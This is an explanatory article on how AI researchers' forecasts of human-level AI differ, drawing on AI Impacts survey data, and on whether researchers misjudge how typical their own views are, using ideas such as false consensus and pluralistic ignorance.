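# Disagreement about AI timelines and researchers' mistaken belief that their own view is typical

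## AI timelines and beliefs about what other researchers believe

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as a single date or as probabilities over many dates. AI researchers' timelines differ by decades, and many researchers may not know it. In *Some survey results!*, a blog post about a survey of machine learning researchers, Katja Grace (2017) remarked that "researchers don't seem to be aware that their predictions vary a lot". This was a passing comment on a result that she and her co-authors had left out of their paper. The direct evidence for it is still thin. It comes from one multiple-choice question, which her group has since asked new samples of researchers.

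Judging whether she was right requires knowing both what researchers expect of AI and what they think other researchers expect, which are easy to confuse.

### What a timeline states

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI clever enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A forecaster's median date is the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving, here 2034. A summary that gave only this date would omit the 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and the 25% chance that it arrives after 2045 or never. Two people can share a median date of 2040 even if one is nearly sure AGI will arrive in the 2030s or 2040s and the other would not be surprised by any date between next year and 2150. They would have reason to make quite different plans, but their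 median dates alone would not show why.

A timeline also needs a stated level of ability, which can be narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Most of the public argument is about something broader, loosely called "human-level AI", and timelines for that depend heavily on how it is defined. In October 2026, the outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed. The poll is small, but it shows that a researcher can believe "human-level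 AI" has already arrived without making any unusual claim about what machines can do.

AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group Grace belongs to, therefore uses its own two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

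In the latest round of the group's survey, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. The gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. There is no settled explanation, but the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which found a similar gap a year earlier, lists several candidates. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through concrete cases may lead people to give later dates. Some respondents may also have pictured adoption rather than feasibility, or included physical work that they did not count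 among "tasks". Two researchers whose forecasts seem to be half a century apart may therefore be dating different events.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Most evidence on AI researchers' timelines as a group comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2022 survey covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and had 738 participants. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues and offered a $50 reward, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of the working addresses according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2024 round, published only in September 2026, had a response rate of 10% and 1,580 respondents in the final analysis. Portfolio notes that, according to the investigators, researchers at the companies building the most advanced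 systems are probably underrepresented in that round because those companies now publish less at the venues sampled.

Each person who gets a timeline question supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them receive fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the years. The other half receive fixed horizons, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and fill in the probabilities, a format that tends to produce later dates. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a gamma distribution, a family of curves that can put most of the probability early and still leave a long tail of late dates. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent's curve gives to arrival by year t, and N people answered, the aggregate forecast is the plain average:

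F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which the pooled curve F(t) reaches 50%. It need not match any one researcher's opinion.

### Second-order beliefs

A researcher may believe that HLMI will probably exist by 2040, and also that most of their colleagues think so. The second is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people believe, and either one can be right when the other is wrong.

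Researchers can test their beliefs about their colleagues' AI timelines now by asking those colleagues, but they can't test a prediction that a certain kind of AI will arrive by 2040 until it arrives or 2040 passes. A survey that asks people to predict their colleagues' answers, then compares the predictions with the actual answers, is called a metasurvey. Social scientists already use this method on other subjects. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a study in eleven countries, compared the share of people who think climate change is mainly human-caused with the share that their compatriots guessed. Brazilians guessed about 12 percentage points too low, and Chinese respondents about 17 points too high.

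### Three ways to misjudge a field

Suppose a field has five researchers who all define HLMI the same way. Their median dates for its arrival are 2029, 2033, 2040, 2060 and 2100.

| Researcher | Own median date | Years from the middle of the group (2040) | Average years from the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2029 | 11 | 29 |
| Bruno | 2033 | 7 | 26 |
| Carla | 2040 | 0 | 25 |
| Dmitri | 2060 | 20 | 30 |
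| Esther | 2100 | 60 | 60 |

If Ada thinks the middle researcher says 2031, her guess is nine years too early. She will think her own forecast is close to the centre of opinion, when it is the earliest of the five.

Carla might correctly believe that her own forecast, 2040, is in the middle, but wrongly suppose that everyone else's falls between 2035 and 2045. She underestimates the spread of forecasts, which is actually 71 years, and all four of her colleagues' forecasts fall outside the range she expects.

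Dmitri could be mistaken about his own position. Because he has never heard Esther's view, he might assume that nobody has a later date than his and think he is the field's most sceptical researcher, when he is fourth of five. An error about position often results from an error about the middle or the spread, as it does here, but it can also occur without one. Dmitri could know all five dates and still call himself typical because he has never compared his own date with the others. Or he may consider twenty years a small difference, in which case he has made no factual mistake and is only using the word "typical" broadly.

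Disagreement between researchers is also different from each researcher's own uncertainty, and the aggregate forecast mixes the two. If each of the five is certain of his or her date, the average curve is a staircase that climbs 20 percentage points in each of 2029, 2033, 2040, 2060 and 2100, passing 50% in 2040. Five people who each gave all of those years a 20% chance would produce the same average curve, but they would agree completely, whereas the first group disagrees by up to 71 years. Only the individual curves reveal the disagreement. The narrow band that AI Impacts draws around its aggregate forecast shows how precisely the sample estimates the average, not how much respondents disagree. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, attribute to the larger sample.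 They say that respondents' predictions had not converged.

Grace claimed that researchers do not know the spread of their forecasts, but the question behind her remark was about each respondent's position: how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Bruno, who is seven years from the middle, could answer "not much" while knowing that his colleagues' forecasts range from 2029 to 2100, so his answer alone would reveal no error. The inference needs the whole set of answers. If all five said "not much", some would have to be wrong or consider 20 or even 60 years not much, because the members of a scattered group cannot all be near its middle.

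### False consensus and pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists have named two patterns of error in second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe. Ross, Greene and House (1977) introduced the first in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. The effect occurs when people who hold a view think it is more common than people who don't hold it do. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, gives the looser everyday definition, in which people overestimate how many others share their view. The original definition compares two groups, and Ross and colleagues insisted on this. A man who would walk a tightrope between skyscrapers can show the effect even if he knows that few of his peers would join him, as long as he thinks the choice is less odd than other people do.

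Of the five researchers, Ada, Bruno and Carla think HLMI will probably exist by 2045, so the true share holding this early view is 60%. Suppose these three guess that 80% of the field agrees with them, while Dmitri and Esther guess that only 40% of the field holds the early view. This gap is a false consensus effect, and here each camp overestimates its own share. The gap shows that at least one camp is wrong, because the two gave different estimates of the same number, but it does not show who is wrong. If Dmitri and Esther had guessed 60%, there would still be a false consensus effect, even though their estimate would be exactly right.

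Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different view from their own. It usually affects a majority. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* gives the example of Americans, most of whom preferred to conduct foreign policy together with other countries, though many of them thought the majority wanted their country to act alone. This would happen among the five if Dmitri and Esther did all the talking at conferences, and Ada, Bruno and Carla each concluded that only 40% of the field shared the early view. Each of the three would then believe they were in the minority, even though the three of them are the majority.

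False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur together, even though the first draws a person's picture of the field towards his or her own opinion and the second pushes it away. False consensus is a difference between the camps' estimates, while pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about where the majority lies. Suppose the early three guess, as before, that 40% of the field shares their view, and Dmitri and Esther guess 20%. The early three wrongly believe they are a minority, but they still rate their view as twice as common as their opponents do, which satisfies the definition of false consensus. If Dmitri and Esther also guessed 40%, the whole field would make the same mistake and there would be no false consensus effect. Ross and colleagues allowed for such combinations in their original paper.

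Someone can also misestimate how common a view is and still know which view the majority holds. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* draws this distinction for public opinion in the United States. If 60% of the field holds the early view, Ada would be off by twenty points whether she guessed 80% or 40%, but only the 40% guess would get the majority wrong.

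### Typical, in the majority, and right

Researchers who learn what their colleagues forecast can easily conclude too much about their own forecasts, because being typical, being in the majority and being right are three different things.

Carla is the most typical of the five because her date is the middle one. Ada is less typical, but she and Carla are both in the majority on whether HLMI will probably exist by 2045. If the question is about 2035 instead, Ada is in a minority of two. Whether a researcher is in the majority therefore depends on the year in the question, and any year could be chosen. A view can also be common without being held by a majority, and the person with the middle date may have no colleagues with similar dates, as with Carla, whose date is more than six years from anyone else's.

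None of this shows who is right. If HLMI arrives in 2061, Dmitri's median date will have been the closest, even though he was neither the middle researcher nor on the majority side at 2045. Even then, one date would be weak evidence of skill, because a median is only one point on a forecast. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack skill in forecasting, and that readers should not treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

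The typical forecast can also change quickly. The aggregate 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. A researcher who said 2060 both times matched the aggregate in 2022 and was thirteen years later than it in 2023. If that researcher still felt typical in late 2023, the belief was about a year out of date, though the change in the aggregate did not make the researcher's own forecast any better or worse.

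## How far apart researchers are on when human-level AI will arrive

In October 2023, AI Impacts asked several hundred AI researchers how likely HLMI was within ten years. At least 15% answered zero, and at least another 15% answered 50% or more. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the answers to that survey as respondents typed them, before any curve-fitting or averaging. In his table of HLMI figures, the first three rows come from respondents who filled in years and the last three from those who filled in probabilities.

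| Question about HLMI (2023) | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

Counting from 2023, the middle 70% of researchers who answered in years (the 15th to 85th percentiles) gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2030 and 2073. The other 30% gave dates at or beyond those limits. A doctoral student who was 25 in 2023 would reach 2030 soon after finishing the degree and 2073 after retiring.

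Individual researchers were also very unsure. The median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance of human-level AI and 50 years for a 90% chance. That 45-year range is about as wide as the 43-year gap between the early and late researchers. Two people whose dates for a 50% chance are decades apart may therefore agree that many dates are possible. Their answers about the next ten years are harder to reconcile, because a person who answers 0% rules out something that another person thinks has a 50% chance of happening.

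### From three answers to one date

The gamma curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's three answers has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. Its density at t years from now is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where the denominator makes the total probability come to 1. Adding up the density from now until year t gives F(t), the chance that HLMI has arrived by then. If the person's three answers are probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitting program looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

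[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

A respondent whose answers matched the medians in the table would give a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits these answers closely, reaching 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 53.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, though, so it can't match every set of three answers. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, while the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, the average barely moved, so the bad fits do not explain the headline date.

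AI Impacts averages the probabilities respondents give rather than the years they name, and there is a good reason to do so. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the mean answer was 1,310 because a few people gave enormous numbers. A probability has to be between 0% and 100%, which limits how far one person can shift the average. A minority can still pull it some way from the typical answer. The mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18%, while the median was 10%.

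Adamczewski preferred to use the median curve and to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers, because he considered the two questions nearly the same. This gave a 50% date of 2073, compared with the published 2047 for HLMI alone. He had very little confidence that the median was better than the mean, and moderate confidence in pooling the questions. He was much surer that a summary should show how much individual forecasts differ. In his pooled results, a quarter of researchers gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 25% to 100%.

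The narrow band in AI Impacts' own chart shows the uncertainty in the average forecast, not the spread of individual forecasts. The analysts calculate it with a method called the bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw a random sample from the respondents and compute its average, then mark the range that holds 95% of the averages. Suppose 850 people state the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The 95% band will extend about 2 points either side of the average. With 3,400 people who disagree just as much, it will extend about 1 point. Adamczewski found that a band holding 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

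### How the average has moved

The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In the latest round, which AI Impacts fielded in December 2024, the date was 2042. Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally reported 37 years until HLMI. Grace and colleagues attribute the one-year change to small corrections in the code and data cleaning.

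As Portfolio points out, researchers' expected wait for human-level AI shrank from 45 years to 18 over the eight years between the first survey and the latest. If they had stuck to 2061, it would have fallen only to 37 years. AI Impacts titled the latest report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

Almost all of the change in forecasts came after 2022, and the largest part of it within about a year. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Surprisingly, forecasts for concrete achievements hardly changed. Respondents in both years estimated when AI would be able to do the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the dates moved one year earlier, though 11 moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected in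 less than ten years, which left little room for earlier dates, but the contrast also suggests that researchers are not firmly committed to their dates for HLMI.

If researchers have kept revising their forecasts at roughly this pace since December 2024, the 2042 estimate is already out of date.

### How much of the spread comes from the question

In 2023, respondents asked for years gave an aggregate wait of 17 years for HLMI, while those asked for probabilities gave 34. AI Impacts had assigned the two forms at random, so the groups should have held much the same opinions, and the difference must come almost entirely from the form of the question. Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate forecast, and the headline date weights them equally. Even the 34-year wait is shorter than the combined 37 years from 2022, so the estimate fell whichever form is used for 2023.

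Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a larger difference. The 2023 survey gave 2047 for HLMI (tasks) and 2116 for FAOL (occupations), and the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round. It is plausible that some respondents pictured adoption, because even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a specialist review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

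Works that quote a date from the survey mostly leave out the later one, for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that quoted a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

Researchers also disagree more about FAOL than about HLMI. Among respondents who filled in years, the middle 70% put a 50% chance of FAOL anywhere from 20 to 200 years away. When Adamczewski plotted the chances individual respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found two clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. The average falls between them, where there are few respondents. He found no such split for HLMI, where opinion is spread more evenly.

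Differences in wording cannot explain the whole spread, because everyone in a given row of the table answered the same question in the same form. The 43-year gap between the early and the late answers is within a single row.

Forecasts for retail salespeople, whose job most people understand, are as scattered as those for HLMI. Asked for the chance that machines could do this job better and more cheaply by 2043, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 10% to 98%. For HLMI by the same year, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%. Two researchers may have different tasks in mind when they read "every task", but that vagueness alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

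Adamczewski suggests that, because the answers depend so heavily on the form of the question, a purist might say that expert opinion is undefined or unstable, and that researchers do not exactly disagree. If two colleagues answer 15 years and 35 years, but either would have answered quite differently had the question taken the other form, the 20-year gap may reflect unsettled opinions more than disagreement. AI Impacts gives each respondent the same form throughout, to avoid confusion, so its comparison of the two forms cannot show how much one person's answers would shift. It could test for this instability by asking the same people in both forms, or by asking them again a month later.

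Instability of this kind probably explains some of the 43 years, but probably not all of them. Answers to the two forms differ by a factor of about two, while the 85th percentile answer on the years form is seven times the 15th. So it is reasonable to think that researchers differ by decades on HLMI, though exactly how many is much less certain.

### Differences between groups

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. That gap is far smaller than the spread across the whole sample, so people with similar educations must still disagree by decades.

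*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which answers monthly surveys and includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. In the institute's June 2026 update on AI timelines, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Training in forecasting, rather than in AI or economics, seems to have made little difference to the median date.

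The 2050 date is hard to compare with the AI Impacts survey's 2042 because the definitions differ. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a high standard of performance, but it excludes the physical work that HLMI includes.

The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who gave exactly these two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would reach 50% only some years later. The 2042 date for HLMI assumes only that science continues without major disruption, so the institute's experts are further from the AI Impacts respondents than the two dates suggest.

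The 80% is the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so it is a forecast about the panelists' judgments as well as about AI. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, originally presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that a rapid-progress scenario best matches the state of AI. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

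Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and from models that extrapolate from computing power and investment in hardware.

The earliest answers came from the Cybernews poll of October 2026. Besides the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll was small, used a much weaker definition than HLMI, and took place almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey, so the difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to people changing their minds.

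The poll suggests that researchers who think current methods are inadequate don't always give late dates. Of the respondents, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Given the 66% above, at least 18% must have held both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is at most five years away. They apparently think the breakthrough could happen soon or already has.

According to Portfolio, the heads of the leading AI laboratories, whose forecasts reach the newspapers, expect much more progress than the median LEAP expert. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is at the early end. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement. An AI system could conceivably do that and still be unable to wire a house, so this isn't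 a forecast of HLMI, but it suggests that he expects HLMI before the 2070s.

Public sceptics can still expect human-level AI earlier than the survey average of 2042. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has argued against the shortest timelines, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, as calling large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. This claim is about method and implies no particular date, so a researcher could agree with LeCun and still have a short timeline if they thought a better method was close.

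### Do the respondents represent the field?

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites do not reply. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a blog post on the 2023 results, a reader called lilly argued that the 15% response rate made the survey hard to trust. The commenter suggested that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks of AI, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently.

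Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is unremarkable. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26%, in which larger mailing lists tended to get lower rates. For lists of more than 20,000 people, like theirs, a rate of around 10% would be normal. A survey of life scientists had a rate of 15.7%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace adds that people have underrated the survey because of misunderstandings, perhaps partly caused by her group's terse write-up of the 2022 round.

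A survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample if the people who replied differ from those who did not. Suppose half of the respondents give HLMI even odds of arriving within 20 years. If respondents make up 15% of the field and nothing is known about the other 85%, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%.

The evidence on whether respondents were representative is mixed. The investigators found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, which is reassuring about the characteristics they could observe. Even a moderate imbalance would not matter much. For example, if the share of respondents educated in Asia were ten percentage points too low, the 11-year difference between the groups would make the average date only about one year too late.

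But lilly's objection concerns an attitude, and nobody can look up the attitudes of people who didn't respond. There is some reason to take the objection seriously for the risk estimates, because respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. It is less clear how overrepresenting such people would affect the timeline estimates.

Another problem is that the 2024 round, for which AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies. If those researchers share their employers' expectations, the survey's average date is too late.

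These doubts affect the average forecast more than the spread. Sampling bias can make a field look more divided than it is. In the most extreme case, all of the 85% who did not reply in 2023 would have put the date for even odds of HLMI between 7 and 50 years away. The share of the field at or beyond those limits would then be about 4.5%, instead of the 30% found among respondents. For that to happen, non-respondents would have to agree with one another far more than respondents did, and nobody has offered a reason why they should. The critics believe the survey missed researchers who are unworried about AI, and the investigators believe it missed researchers at the leading companies. If the first group tends to expect HLMI late and the second expects it early, a complete survey would find more disagreement.

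## What researchers say when asked how far they differ from the typical researcher

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* contains the question behind Grace's remark that researchers seem unaware how much their predictions vary. Respondents choose "A lot", "A moderate amount" or "Not much" to indicate how far they think they "disagree with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI will exist". Those who disagree can then write why they think they do.

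The question comes at the fourth of seven steps, after respondents have made their own forecasts. Only some respondents see it, because that step also has questions about the causes of AI progress and about progress in the respondent's own research area, and AI Impacts gives each person a random selection. AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire used the same wording and the same three answer options.

### The answers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

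More than half of the respondents to the 2016 survey chose "not much", according to Grace, who gave neither the exact share nor the number of people who answered. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that 118 people answered a companion question in the same block, about whether people's worries over AI come from misunderstanding the research, so the disagreement question probably had about as many answers.

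AI Impacts' page of 2022 survey results omits the disagreement question. The journal article by Grace and colleagues covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and gives both years' answers to the companion question, but it gives only the 2023 answers to the disagreement question. The 2022 data are public, so anyone could count the missing answers. They would be useful because the 2022 survey closed a few months before ChatGPT came out.

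Grace and colleagues report that of the 671 people who answered in 2023, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". So most respondents, 56%, acknowledged at least a moderate disagreement with the typical researcher. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about four percentage points, so random sampling error is unlikely to have produced that majority. In 2016, by contrast, most respondents thought they held the typical view.

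It is less clear that researchers' beliefs changed between the two surveys. A sample of 118 has a margin of error of about nine points, and the 2016 share is given as "more than half". If that share was 51%, the fall to 44% could easily be chance. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the share was about 54% or higher.

The 2023 sample also drew on more venues than the 2016 one, but this probably matters little. Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents from the two original conferences with the rest, and the two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months. They did not publish the same comparison for the disagreement question, however.

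If there was a real change, public argument about AI may have caused it. By October 2023 two widely publicised open letters had called attention to the dangers of AI, and a researcher who followed the reaction would have found it hard to believe that the whole field agreed. This is only a guess, because the letters were more about safety than timelines. A better test would compare the same people's answers over time. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey and gave those who took part again the same questions. Their answers could show whether individuals changed their minds, but at most about 118 people could have answered the disagreement question both times, and probably far fewer did.

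### How many of the "not much" answers could be right

The answers alone do not establish Grace's claim, because some researchers really are near the middle. In 2023 about 295 people, or 44% of respondents, said "not much". All of them could have been right if their forecasts were the closest to the typical one.

An illustrative example shows how wide a range that 44% would cover. Take each researcher's wait for HLMI to be the number of years until he or she gives it a 50% chance of existing. Suppose that the waits follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median wait is 20 years and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. The central 44% of researchers lie between the 28th and 72nd percentiles, which are 0.583 standard deviations either side of the middle. The limits are therefore

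20 × e^(−0.583) ≈ 11 years

20 × e^(0.583) ≈ 36 years

These numbers are invented, but they resemble the real ones. The 15th and 85th percentiles are 7 and 56 years in the example, and were 7 and 50 among the 2023 respondents who filled in years.

Counting from 2023, the central 44% of researchers would expect HLMI between 2034 and 2059. The typical date would be 2043, so a researcher at the late end of that range would differ from it by 16 years. The whole inference depends on whether 16 years counts as "not much".

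There is a good case that "not much" is a reasonable description of the disagreement. The previous section described a respondent whose three answers matched the survey medians. The curve fitted to those answers gives HLMI about a one in four chance of arriving within 11 years, and about the same chance of taking longer than 36. Someone that unsure would find both 2034 and 2059 quite plausible. A colleague whose best guess was either date would be weighing the same possibilities a little differently.

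The counterargument is that the two dates call for different plans. A child born in 2023 would be 11 in 2034 and 36 in 2059. The child's parents, school and government would want to know which date to expect, and would be surprised to hear that researchers at both ends of this range considered themselves close to the typical view.

The survey doesn't define "not much" in years, so the number of respondents who must be wrong depends on how many years the reader counts as "not much". The table applies three standards to the same invented distribution and assumes that 44% answered "not much", as in 2023.

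| "Not much" means within this many years of the typical date | Share of researchers who qualify | Smallest share of all respondents who must be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 24% |
| 10 years | 41% | 3% |
| 15 years | 63% | 0% |

If "not much" means a difference of at most five years, about a quarter of respondents misjudged how far they differ from the typical researcher, but possibly none did if it can mean as much as fifteen.

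The true figures could be far higher than these minimums, because the published totals don't show how respondents' answers relate to their forecasts. If the two were unrelated, 56% of the people who said "not much" would fall outside the central band, or about a quarter of all respondents. If the answers were exactly backwards, everyone who said "not much", or 44% of respondents, would fall outside it.

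Grace had better grounds for her inference in 2017 than the 2023 survey would have given her. In 2016, respondents who filled in years gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. More than half of respondents said they disagreed "not much", but if forecasts were as scattered in proportion to the median as in the example, only 20% were within ten years of the typical date. By that standard, over 30% would have been wrong in 2016, compared with at least 3% in 2023. Much of the difference comes from the shorter median wait in 2023, because the same proportional scatter then puts forecasts fewer years apart.

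The small number of people who said "a lot" may be better evidence of a mistake than the large number who said "not much". Suppose again that every 2023 respondent was right, and that the 10% who said "a lot" were the most extreme tenth of the field. In the example, they would expect to wait less than 4 years or more than 104. Somebody who expected HLMI in 2120, 77 years after the typical date, would have to call that a moderate disagreement, which is stranger than calling 16 years "not much". People may treat all very late dates as much the same, or be too unsure of them to feel that they disagree with anyone. But some respondents probably did not realise how extreme their forecasts were.

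In its blog post on the 2023 results, AI Impacts wrote that "individuals disagreed a lot" in their timeline answers. Only a tenth of respondents said that they themselves disagreed a lot with the typical researcher. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because researchers on opposite sides of the typical view are further from each other than either is from that view.

### What respondents may have had in mind

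AI Impacts did not define "the typical AI researcher", which could mean the middle person in the whole field or the kind of colleague the respondent meets at work. The two readings would have led to quite different answers in 2016, when Grace reports that the aggregate wait for HLMI was 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. A researcher educated in Asia who expected HLMI in 30 years could truthfully have said "not much" when thinking of the people they had studied with, even though their forecast was 44 years earlier than that of researchers educated in North America. A respondent who thinks of local colleagues may be right about them but still wrong to suppose that the rest of the field resembles them.

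Other respondents may have compared researchers with the public. In 2016, 74 people described what they thought were the most important misunderstandings behind public worries about AI. By AI Impacts' count, 13 said that people underestimate how far away human-level AI is at the current rate of progress, and only 2 said that people overestimate it. Someone who mostly hears outsiders make predictions that seem too early might assume that researchers know better, without noticing that some researchers expect human-level AI just as soon.

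The question also doesn't cover the direction of the disagreement. Someone who answers "a lot" may expect HLMI much earlier or much later than they think their colleagues do. The written explanations might show which, but AI Impacts' page of 2016 results categorizes only the answers about misunderstandings, not the reasons people gave for disagreeing.

The word "disagree" is also ambiguous. A researcher whose 50% date matches the field's median, but who is far more certain of it than most colleagues are of theirs, could reasonably answer "a moderate amount".

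Some respondents probably had no clear idea what their colleagues thought. They could skip the question, but they couldn't answer that they didn't know. Grace and colleagues report that, on average, 96% of those who saw a question in the 2023 survey answered it. In the same survey, only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI or something like it would be developed. Many of the others must have been guessing at the opinions of colleagues who hadn't thought hard about it either. Someone with no idea could safely choose "a moderate amount", the middle option, or "not much", the smallest claim. It is hard to say which way such answers shift the totals.

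AI Impacts also asks each respondent to forecast either HLMI or full automation of labor (FAOL), for which respondents give much later dates, but the disagreement question always refers to HLMI. Someone who had just forecast that full automation would take 90 years might have had that number in mind when thinking about the typical researcher's view of HLMI, or might have made up a new HLMI forecast on the spot, which the survey would not have recorded.

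### A test using the existing data

It would be most useful to know whether the people who said "not much" had typical forecasts, but there appears to be no published comparison of each respondent's forecast with their answer to the disagreement question. AI Impacts has collected both from many of the same people, and Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data online.

To make this comparison, an analyst could take the respondents who answered both the HLMI question and the disagreement question and rank them from earliest forecast to latest. Those who filled in years and those who filled in probabilities would need separate rankings, because the two forms produce different dates. The analyst could then divide each ranking into fifths, combine the matching fifths, and calculate what share of each combined fifth said "not much".

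The table shows three possible results of this cross-tabulation. The numbers are invented, but each column averages 44%, the share of all respondents who said "not much" in 2023.

| Respondent's own HLMI forecast | If researchers know their position | If researchers assume others agree with them | If everyone thinks the field expects HLMI early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest fifth | 15% | 44% | 70% |
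| Second fifth | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| Middle fifth | 70% | 44% | 45% |
| Fourth fifth | 60% | 44% | 30% |
| Latest fifth | 15% | 44% | 15% |

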